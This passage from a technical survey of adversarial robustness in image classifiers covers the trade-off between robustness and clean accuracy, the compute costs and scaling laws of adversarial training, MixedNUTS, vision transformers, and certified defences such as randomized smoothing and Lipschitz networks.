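That only nine of the 68 entries set a record is weak evidence that most of the work was incremental, because few projects can set a record in any field. If 68 results arrived in random order, with no progress over time, about five of them would set a record. Many of the researchers were also not trying to set one. Five entries are about faster training or compressed networks, and many others test a new idea on a small network without extra images to keep the comparison fair.

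The sources of the gains are better evidence that the work was incremental. Gowal and colleagues' 6-point advance in 2020, the largest since TRADES, involved no major new idea. About half came from a larger network. The rest came from weight averaging, SiLU, a better selection of photographs and more weight on them during training, each of which added about a point on its own. Gowal and colleagues described the result as "an accumulation of small factors" and thought that fundamentally new techniques might be needed.

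## 2018–2026: what robustness costs in accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network against increasingly large L-infinity perturbations. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.20% without adversarial training, 89.64% with perturbations of up to 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Mixing clean images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the loss of clean accuracy might be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple kind of artificial data.

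### One strong feature and many weak ones

In this data, a "picture" belongs to class +1 or class −1 and consists of one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average of η for class +1 or −η for class −1. If d is 3,072 and η is 0.054, a single weak feature has the right sign only 52% of the time, but the average of all 3,072 has the right sign 99.9% of the time because most of the noise cancels out.

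An attacker who can change every number by 2η, or about 0.11, can't flip the strong feature but can move the average of the weak features from η to −η. The weak features of a +1 picture then look exactly like those of a −1 picture. A classifier that uses only the weak features gets nearly every attacked picture wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

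Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. On clean pictures the weak features follow the pattern of the correct class, so a classifier errs whenever it goes against them. Let a be how often it does so when the strong feature agrees with the weak ones, and b how often when the strong feature disagrees. The features agree in 95% of clean pictures, so the clean error rate is

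$$\delta = 0.95\,a + 0.05\,b$$

After the attack, the weak features follow the pattern of the wrong class, so the classifier is right only when it goes against them. The strong feature now disagrees with them in 95% of pictures, which makes the accuracy under attack 0.05a + 0.95b. For a given δ this is highest when a is zero and b is δ/0.05. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, the limit is

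$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

On this distribution, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. More training data does not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

The proof gives no figure for photographs, since nobody knows what p would be for them. It also assumes that a small change can make one class look just like another, whereas images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far apart. Still, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple case, when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation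 with the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 undefended ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller changes. That would make sense if their extra accuracy came from weak features, but the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a network trained to be robust has to lose.

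### Too little data as the cause

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argued that a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist, because people do not notice such small perturbations. They blamed the loss of accuracy on limited training data, and showed that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate.

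Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The true weights are 1 and 0, but the model has no data yet. Training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data, so it sets both to 0, which is correct for the second. A correct new example then shows that the weights add up to 1, and training changes both to 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the model's predictions get worse overall. Another example that determined both weights would remove the problem.

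Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labelled examples, all very close to the training images. Fitting them can make a network less accurate on images further away, unless it has enough data to learn to classify both.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that with few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. A theoretical model by Min, Chen and Karbasi, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, could reconcile these findings. In the model, the accuracy lost by resisting a weak attacker first grows with more data and then disappears. If the attacker is strong enough to change an image's true class, the loss remains however much data there is.

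Raghunathan and colleagues then added the 500,000 machine-labelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues had collected. At 8/255, this raised an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy against PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same photographs raised a standard model's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between the two models, when trained on the same data, therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

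A smaller network trained with the extra photographs to resist changes of up to 2/255 reached 95.15% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.63% for a standard model. However, the standard model was trained without those photographs and would probably have improved with them too, so robustness may still have reduced accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that their method removes the loss of accuracy in a simple linear problem without noise, but left open whether enough unlabelled images would remove it for neural networks.

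The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of change a network is trained to withstand. Training a network to withstand small rotations and shifts raised its accuracy on ordinary images slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Both accuracies rose on the leaderboard

The networks that set robustness records on RobustBench also became more accurate on clean images between 2018 and 2024, so robustness and clean accuracy are not strictly opposed. The record network of 2018 had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the record network of 2024 had 93.68% and 73.71%. The table shows how these gains depended on the training images.

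| Network | Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022 | none | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022 (better augmentation) | none | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
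| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |

With only the original training images, WideResNet-34-10's best robust accuracy rose 14 points, while its clean accuracy fell about two points. A second entry from 2022 avoided that loss by varying the training images more effectively, and was almost as robust. Adding images raised both accuracies. For WideResNet-70-16, adding real photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. This supports Raghunathan and colleagues' view that much of the loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data, although training methods also improved over the same period.

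At any given time, researchers still have to choose between higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. Of two WideResNet-28-10 entries from 2023, both trained with generated images, one has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, and the other has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. The first used half as many generated images, so the difference between them only roughly indicates the size of the trade-off.

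### VanillaBench

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply that comparison for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. One set of baselines comes from public rankings of standard models and includes the best model, the median, and the best one available in the year the robust network appeared. Another matches robust networks to standard models by architecture. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 networks and used a similar architecture for another 94.

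| Leaderboard | Defended networks | Average loss against the same architecture (exact matches only) | Average loss against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 points (41 networks) | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 points (9 networks) | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 points (10 networks) | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points (30 networks) | 17.9 points |

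The exact matches are the better measure of how much robustness reduces accuracy. The best standard models often have newer designs, and some were trained on enormous outside collections of images, so they would be more accurate than most robust networks even if adversarial training did not reduce accuracy at all. On CIFAR-100, for example, the best standard model has 96.08% accuracy and a standard WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75%, a difference of 15 points that is unrelated to robustness. The larger figures are still relevant to someone choosing between the best standard model and the best robust one.

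Even the exact comparisons have weaknesses. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel used a published accuracy of 96.0%, while the standard model on RobustBench has 94.78%. Using the lower figure would reduce the loss for networks of that type by 1.2 points. Other choices make the loss look too small. Many of the robust networks were trained on additional or generated images that the standard models lacked. On ImageNet, Bunzel took the baselines from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, which may be why one robust network was 0.39 points more accurate than its baseline.

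The averages also cover the leaderboards' whole history, including defences that attacks later broke. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity ranking average 87.49% clean accuracy, but the ten with the highest AutoAttack scores average 93.65%, so the best current networks lose much less than 7.9 points. The exact loss is uncertain because Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the largest architectures.

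### Combining a robust network with a standard one

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mixed the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, instead of training a single network to be both robust and accurate on ordinary images. The method relies on the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on ordinary images.

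MixedNUTS treats the standard network's top class as 100% certain, gives this answer a weight of 1 − α, and gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of α. When the two networks disagree, MixedNUTS outputs the robust network's answer only if the robust network's probability for it exceeds its probability for the standard network's answer by more than (1 − α)/α. When α is 0.8, the difference must be more than 25 percentage points. For example, if the standard network's answer is "dog" and the robust network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, MixedNUTS outputs "cat". If the robust network gives them 45% and 40%, it outputs "dog".

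On clean images, the standard network can therefore correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the standard network is nearly always wrong, but the robust network is usually confident enough in its correct answers to outweigh it. MixedNUTS also adjusts the robust network's scores with a formula that widens the top class's lead when it is large and narrows it when it is small. Bai and colleagues chose the formula's three settings by trying 512 combinations on 1,000 images, without training either network further.

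| Dataset | Standard network, clean | Robust network, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10, this removed more than a quarter of the robust network's errors on clean images and lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The mixture needs about 25% more computation per image than the robust network alone and has nearly twice as many parameters. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network to control the mixing. On CIFAR-100, with the same two networks, its clean accuracy was higher, at 85.21%, but its robust accuracy was only 38.72%.

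MixedNUTS's measured robustness could have come from gradient masking, because treating an answer as 100% certain leaves an attacker without a usable gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients from a smoother version of the mixture and tested the resulting images on the actual mixture. When they also let the gradient partly bypass the score formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 42.97% to 41.80%. The gradient-free Square Attack then caused no further misclassifications.

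Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the standard network's additional training data. A smaller experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images avoids this problem. Bai and colleagues mixed a standard network with a TRADES network of the same design and got better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than by retraining with different TRADES weights. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original, though its training settings may not have suited its size. Tsipras and colleagues' limit applies to every classifier, including mixtures, so if a mixture does better than a single network on the same images, the single network must be losing more accuracy than the images require.

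### Effects on deployment and on the record

Bai and colleagues wrote that companies rarely deploy robust models, and that companies and their users are understandably reluctant to lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel suggested that a two-point loss might be acceptable in exchange for protection, while a ten-point loss could make a model unusable. Neither presented evidence of how companies decide, but the accuracies on the leaderboard suggest that the early robust networks lost too much accuracy for the protection they provided.

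If all errors are equally harmful, whether a robust network makes fewer errors overall depends on the share of images attacked at 8/255. RobustBench's standard model gets every attacked image wrong. The 2018 record network's accuracy is 7.64 points lower than the standard model's on clean images and 44.04 points higher on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors only if more than about 15% of images are attacked. For the 2024 record network, the threshold is about 1.5%, or about 6% if it is compared with the standard network from MixedNUTS, which has 98.50% clean accuracy. Most services probably see fewer attacks than that, although errors that an attacker chooses may do more harm than ordinary ones.

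Lost clean accuracy is a much weaker explanation for the plateau in robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, so researchers were free to give up clean accuracy to set a record, but the record network has higher clean accuracy than all but five of the other 97 defended networks. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of images that the record network at the time got wrong even without an attack fell from 12.9% to 6.3%. The share it got wrong only under attack fell from 43.1% to 20.0%, which is still most of the remaining error.

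Raising clean accuracy would increase robust accuracy only a little. About 79% of the images that the record network classifies correctly are still classified correctly under attack. If its clean accuracy rose to 98.50% and that proportion stayed the same, its robust accuracy would rise from 73.71% to about 77.5%. The loss of clean accuracy may still have slowed progress indirectly, if companies that did not plan to use robust networks invested less in improving them.

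## 2019–2025: the compute bill and the scaling laws

Adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and most robustness records since 2020 have required even more because they used larger networks, more images or both. From 2019 some researchers tried to reduce the computation needed, and from 2023 others measured how much robust accuracy improves with more of it.

### Why a training iteration costs nine times as much

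In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the values passing through the network. An ordinary iteration therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

Bartoldson and colleagues made the same count for an iteration with the TRADES loss and ten PGD steps.

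| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked images | 2 |
| Backward pass through both predictions, to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of ordinary training, and the attack accounts for 21 of them. Each backward pass in the attack takes only as much compute as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the image and not for the weights. Without the extra terms in TRADES, ten-step adversarial training would take the equivalent of about 23 forward passes, nearly eight times the compute of ordinary training.

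### Free and fast adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image. The procedure then changes the weights to lower the loss and the image to raise it. This gives only one attack step per backward pass, so the procedure trains on the same batch several times in a row, typically eight, and the attack gets stronger with each repeat. To keep the total computation the same, they made one-eighth as many passes through the training set.

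On CIFAR-10, adversarial training that repeated each batch several times took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Its accuracy against twenty steps of PGD was 46.8%, a point higher than with the seven-step method, and its clean accuracy was about a point lower. With only two repeats per batch, accuracy under attack fell to 33.9%.

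Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training. They started it from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of the clean image. They also used general methods for speeding up training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. All the networks in the table used these methods.

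| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

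In their fastest run, Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes, whereas Mądry and colleagues had needed about 80 hours. Wong and colleagues concluded that robust training is no harder than ordinary training, but their table only partly supports this. Most of the time saved came from the general speed-ups and a different network, which cut seven-step training from 80 hours to 69 minutes. Replacing the seven steps with one made training nearly six times faster again, but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points.

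On RobustBench, the free method has a robust accuracy of 41.47% and the fast one 43.21%, both below the 2018 record of 44.04%. Two other fast methods from 2019 and 2020 have 44.83% and 43.93%. These methods made experiments feasible for small research groups, but none set a record. The record networks of 2021, 2023 and 2024 were all trained against ten-step attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

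The two results of 0.00% in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD. This is far worse than robust overfitting, which lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network by about eight points. When Wong and colleagues stopped the first of the two failed runs after about eight of its twelve minutes, the network still had 38.86% accuracy against PGD, so the full run lost robustness that the network had already gained.

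Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attacks. A step of 8 levels from the clean image changes nearly every colour value by exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16 levels from any starting point does the same, because it always reaches or passes the edge of the budget, and projection returns any overshoot to the edge. The network can learn to resist these extreme changes while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones. With a step of 10 levels from a random start, about three-eighths of the values end up inside the budget instead of at its edge, so the attacks are more varied.

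Avoiding the collapse depended on staying within a narrow range of step sizes, which makes one-step training risky for a long and expensive run. The collapse was still a problem in 2026, when *SORA*, a paper on fast adversarial training, used the plain one-step method as a baseline to show how well other methods avoid it.

### A first estimate of what computation buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the length of training, and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. They grouped the networks into 19 bands by the number of operations used in training, took the most robust network in each band, and fitted a curve to the results. Robust accuracy grew in proportion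 to the number of operations raised to the power 0.01.

The exponent is so small that ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to the computation. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling up computation was neither an effective nor an efficient way to make networks robust.

Their best network reached only 60.14%, though, when the record was already 71.07%. They had tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16 with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92% despite carefully checking their code and settings. They took this as a sign that the leading methods depend on small details of the training setup.

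The curve also gives little information about the effect of better training data. Wang and colleagues' 2023 network has the same architecture as that WideResNet-70-16 and trained for five times as long. This should have added about one point according to the fitted curve, but the network scored 70.69%, nearly eleven points more, mainly because it had far more and better synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues did find that accuracy grew faster with computation when networks had synthetic data, and they recommended more research on generating it.

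### Network size, number of images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues included the quality of the synthetic images in their scaling laws. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on images from three generators. They ran one of the generators for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps to vary image quality, which gave seven kinds of training set in all. Four kinds ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, and the other three from 5 million to 30 million. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

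They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and the seven kinds of images ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With their fitted constants filled in, the main formula is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and F is their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. A higher FID, which means worse images, raises this floor. It also shrinks the second term, so adding more images helps less.

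Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to four of the seven kinds of images, and it also predicted the loss on two others well. They left out the lowest-quality kind, which a formula this simple fits poorly. A second rule gives the cost of training:

$$\text{operations}\approx 7{,}822\times N\times D$$

The usual rule for language models has a factor of 6 in place of 7,822. The difference comes partly from the convolutional design, which applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and partly from the attack. A forward pass through a WideResNet takes about 290 operations per parameter, and an adversarial training iteration takes as much compute as 27 forward passes.

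Together, the two rules give the best balance between network size and number of images for a given amount of computation. When image quality is high, network size and number of images should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images. The smaller network reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and takes a third as much computation to run.

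They then trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct synthetic ones. It set the current leaderboard record of 73.71%. Another of their networks, trained without real photographs, still reached 71.7%, above the previous record.

### What the record cost and what more would buy

By the compute rule, training the record network took 7,822 × 366 million × 500 million operations, or about 1.4 × 10²¹, nearly seven times as many as Wang and colleagues' network needed. One high-end chip running at full speed would take about 39 days, though real training runs are slower.

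To turn the loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The table applies both formulas to the record network and to larger hypothetical ones. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives figures about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

| Case | Loss from network size | Loss from number of images | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
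|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.7% |
| 10²⁶ operations, FID 1.65 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.561 | 81.0% |
| Unlimited computation, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited computation, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The last row shows the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported, close to the 90.46% they estimated for people in a small study. They estimated that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

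For comparison, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude language models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forecast compute for human-level robustness on 32-by-32-pixel pictures is therefore at least 10,000 times what most of the 2026 Claude models took to train.

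The record network used only about 1/70,000 of 10²⁶ operations. Robustness researchers have used far less computation than money can buy, so a shortage of computers cannot by itself explain the plateau. They lacked a good reason to use more, because the formula predicts small gains at the current image quality. The next percentage point would take about 2.4 times as much computation as the record, and going from 80% to 81% would take another 15-fold increase. Even using 10²⁶ operations would add only about seven points.

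Improving the training images looks more promising. If the record network had trained on the same number of images with an FID of 0, its predicted accuracy would be about 78%, more than four points higher, with no extra training computation.

### How far the forecast can be trusted

The formulas work well when extrapolated a short way beyond the data. The record network used nearly six times as many operations as the largest run behind the main fit, and its accuracy was within about a point of the prediction. The forecast that human-level robustness would take 10³⁰ operations is less certain because it extrapolates much further. The runs behind the fit cover a roughly thousandfold range of computation, and 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times more than the largest of them.

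The ceiling also depends on the kind of curve chosen, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. Two include a floor on the loss, so they always predict a ceiling on accuracy. The third is a power law without a floor, fitted to the lowest loss reached at each amount of computation. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the three sets of results as similar, but these losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. Because the curves already disagree this much at 10²⁵ operations, they provide little basis for a forecast at 10³⁰.

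Even if there is a floor, a small error in its value greatly changes the computation required. With perfect images, raising the target from 88% to 89% multiplies the computation by about 1,200, because 89% is close to the ceiling. The published constants put that ceiling at 89.8%, slightly below the human estimate, so the curve never quite reaches human level. The other formula with a floor puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%. Given this sensitivity, the figure of 10³⁰ is best read as a sign that the computation required is far too much, rather than as an estimate of the amount.

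The case of perfect images is also uncertain because no generator in the experiments had an FID below 1.65. Even an FID of 0 doesn't guarantee unlimited new information about cats and trucks. FID compares only overall statistics, so copies of the real photographs would also score close to 0.

The forecast also assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for much of what recent language models can do with limited computation, and similar progress in adversarial training would make the forecast obsolete. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly called for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites their work and that of Debenedetti and colleagues as evidence that scale alone does not fully solve the problem for image classifiers.

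### A transformer above the leaderboard record

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) have since achieved a higher score by changing the architecture. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Transformers tend to overfit small datasets, and earlier attempts on CIFAR-10 had fallen well short of the record. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had used. In the table, an epoch is 50,000 training images, the size of the original training set.

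| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The smaller transformer slightly outperformed the WideResNet after the same number of epochs, with a third of the parameters and a little over half the operations per image. Wu and colleagues had also changed the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. To see whether this explained the gain, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the new optimiser, and its robust accuracy rose by only 0.11 points. The advantage seems to come mostly from the architecture, although they also tuned some other settings for the transformer.

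Wu and colleagues describe the 74.97% as a 3.9-point improvement, but they compare it with the 2023 record of 71.07%. It is 1.26 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. At the training speed they give, the longest run would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench does not include Wu and colleagues' network, so the leaderboard's organisers have not confirmed its score. Gradient masking is less of a worry than with many other defences, because they used standard adversarial training with the TRADES loss. If the score is right, the flat line after 2024 partly reflects what researchers submitted, and the record should be about 75%.

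Progress would still be slow. Training the larger transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 took five times the computation and added 2.8 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points from training a WideResNet on five times as many images. The comparison is rough, because the transformer saw most of its images several times, but it suggests that the new architecture raised the starting level but did not make further training much more productive.

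## 2019–2026: defences that tried to go beyond adversarial training

All the confirmed records so far came from adversarial training. Among researchers who looked for alternatives, some tried to prove that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed, some cleaned images before classifying them, and some changed the network itself.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier into one with a mathematical guarantee. The method makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the answer. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer:

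$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations from the mean, so it is 2 for 97.7% and −2 for 2.3%. Suppose σ is 0.25, and the classifier calls 97.7% of the noisy copies "cat" and 2.3% "dog". Then R is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, which equals the leaderboard's L2 budget.

An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. "Cat" loses votes fastest when the boundary between cat and dog is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. If 97.7% of the votes are for "cat", that flat boundary is two standard deviations, or 0.5, from the centre of the cloud. A move of 0.5 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

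At σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts each colour value by tens of levels, and its total L2 length is about 14, or 28 times the attack's budget. Doubling σ lowers the share of votes needed for a radius of 0.5 from 97.7% to 84.1%, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them from a large sample, typically 100,000 copies on CIFAR-10, and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

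### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Smoothing works only if the classifier is accurate on very noisy images, which usually requires training it on such images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by removing the noise first. They passed each noisy copy through a publicly available diffusion model and gave the result to an ordinary classifier with 97.9% clean accuracy. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths, so they only had to select the strength that matched σ.

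Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per copy instead of using its usual chain of small steps. The chain produces better pictures from pure noise, but classifiers were less accurate on its output. The researchers suspected this was because each step adds a little new noise, which destroys information about the original image.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a method classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown. The middle row shows the best earlier result at each radius, so it combines results from several methods.

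| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Best other method before the diffusion denoiser | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues, with a fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose by more than 22 points in three years. Most of that gain came from better ways of training the classifier on noise, and the diffusion model added only the last two points. The classifier used with the diffusion model had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, so those two points may not all be due to the diffusion model. At larger radii, the diffusion method did worse than specially trained classifiers.

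One weakness of denoised smoothing is that the denoiser can add an object that was not in the original picture. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) used the classifier's confidence to find such images and left them out of fine-tuning. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in a 2023 benchmark. The best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore probably somewhat above 65.5%.

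Certification by smoothing is slow. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy copies of an image a second on a high-end chip, so processing 100,000 copies took about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images this way would take one chip about two weeks.

### Guarantees from a single run of the network

A cheaper kind of guarantee uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's scores can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that a network whose constant is at most L keeps its answer under any L2 change shorter than

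$$\frac{\text{lead of the top score over the runner-up}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

If L is 1 and "cat" leads "dog" by 0.34, the radius is 0.24. A large lead guarantees only a small radius if L is also large. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to erase an ordinary network's lead of 10.2. For a network built to have a small L, the answer on the same image was guaranteed not to change for perturbations up to about 0.24.

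Keeping L small is difficult because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 32 layers can stretch a difference by 20%, the bound for the whole network is about 340. Many designs therefore use layers that, like rotations, cannot stretch differences. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such a network with 512 million parameters and added generated images to the training set. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, and its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the network's is at most 55.8% at 0.5, where smoothing is still ahead.

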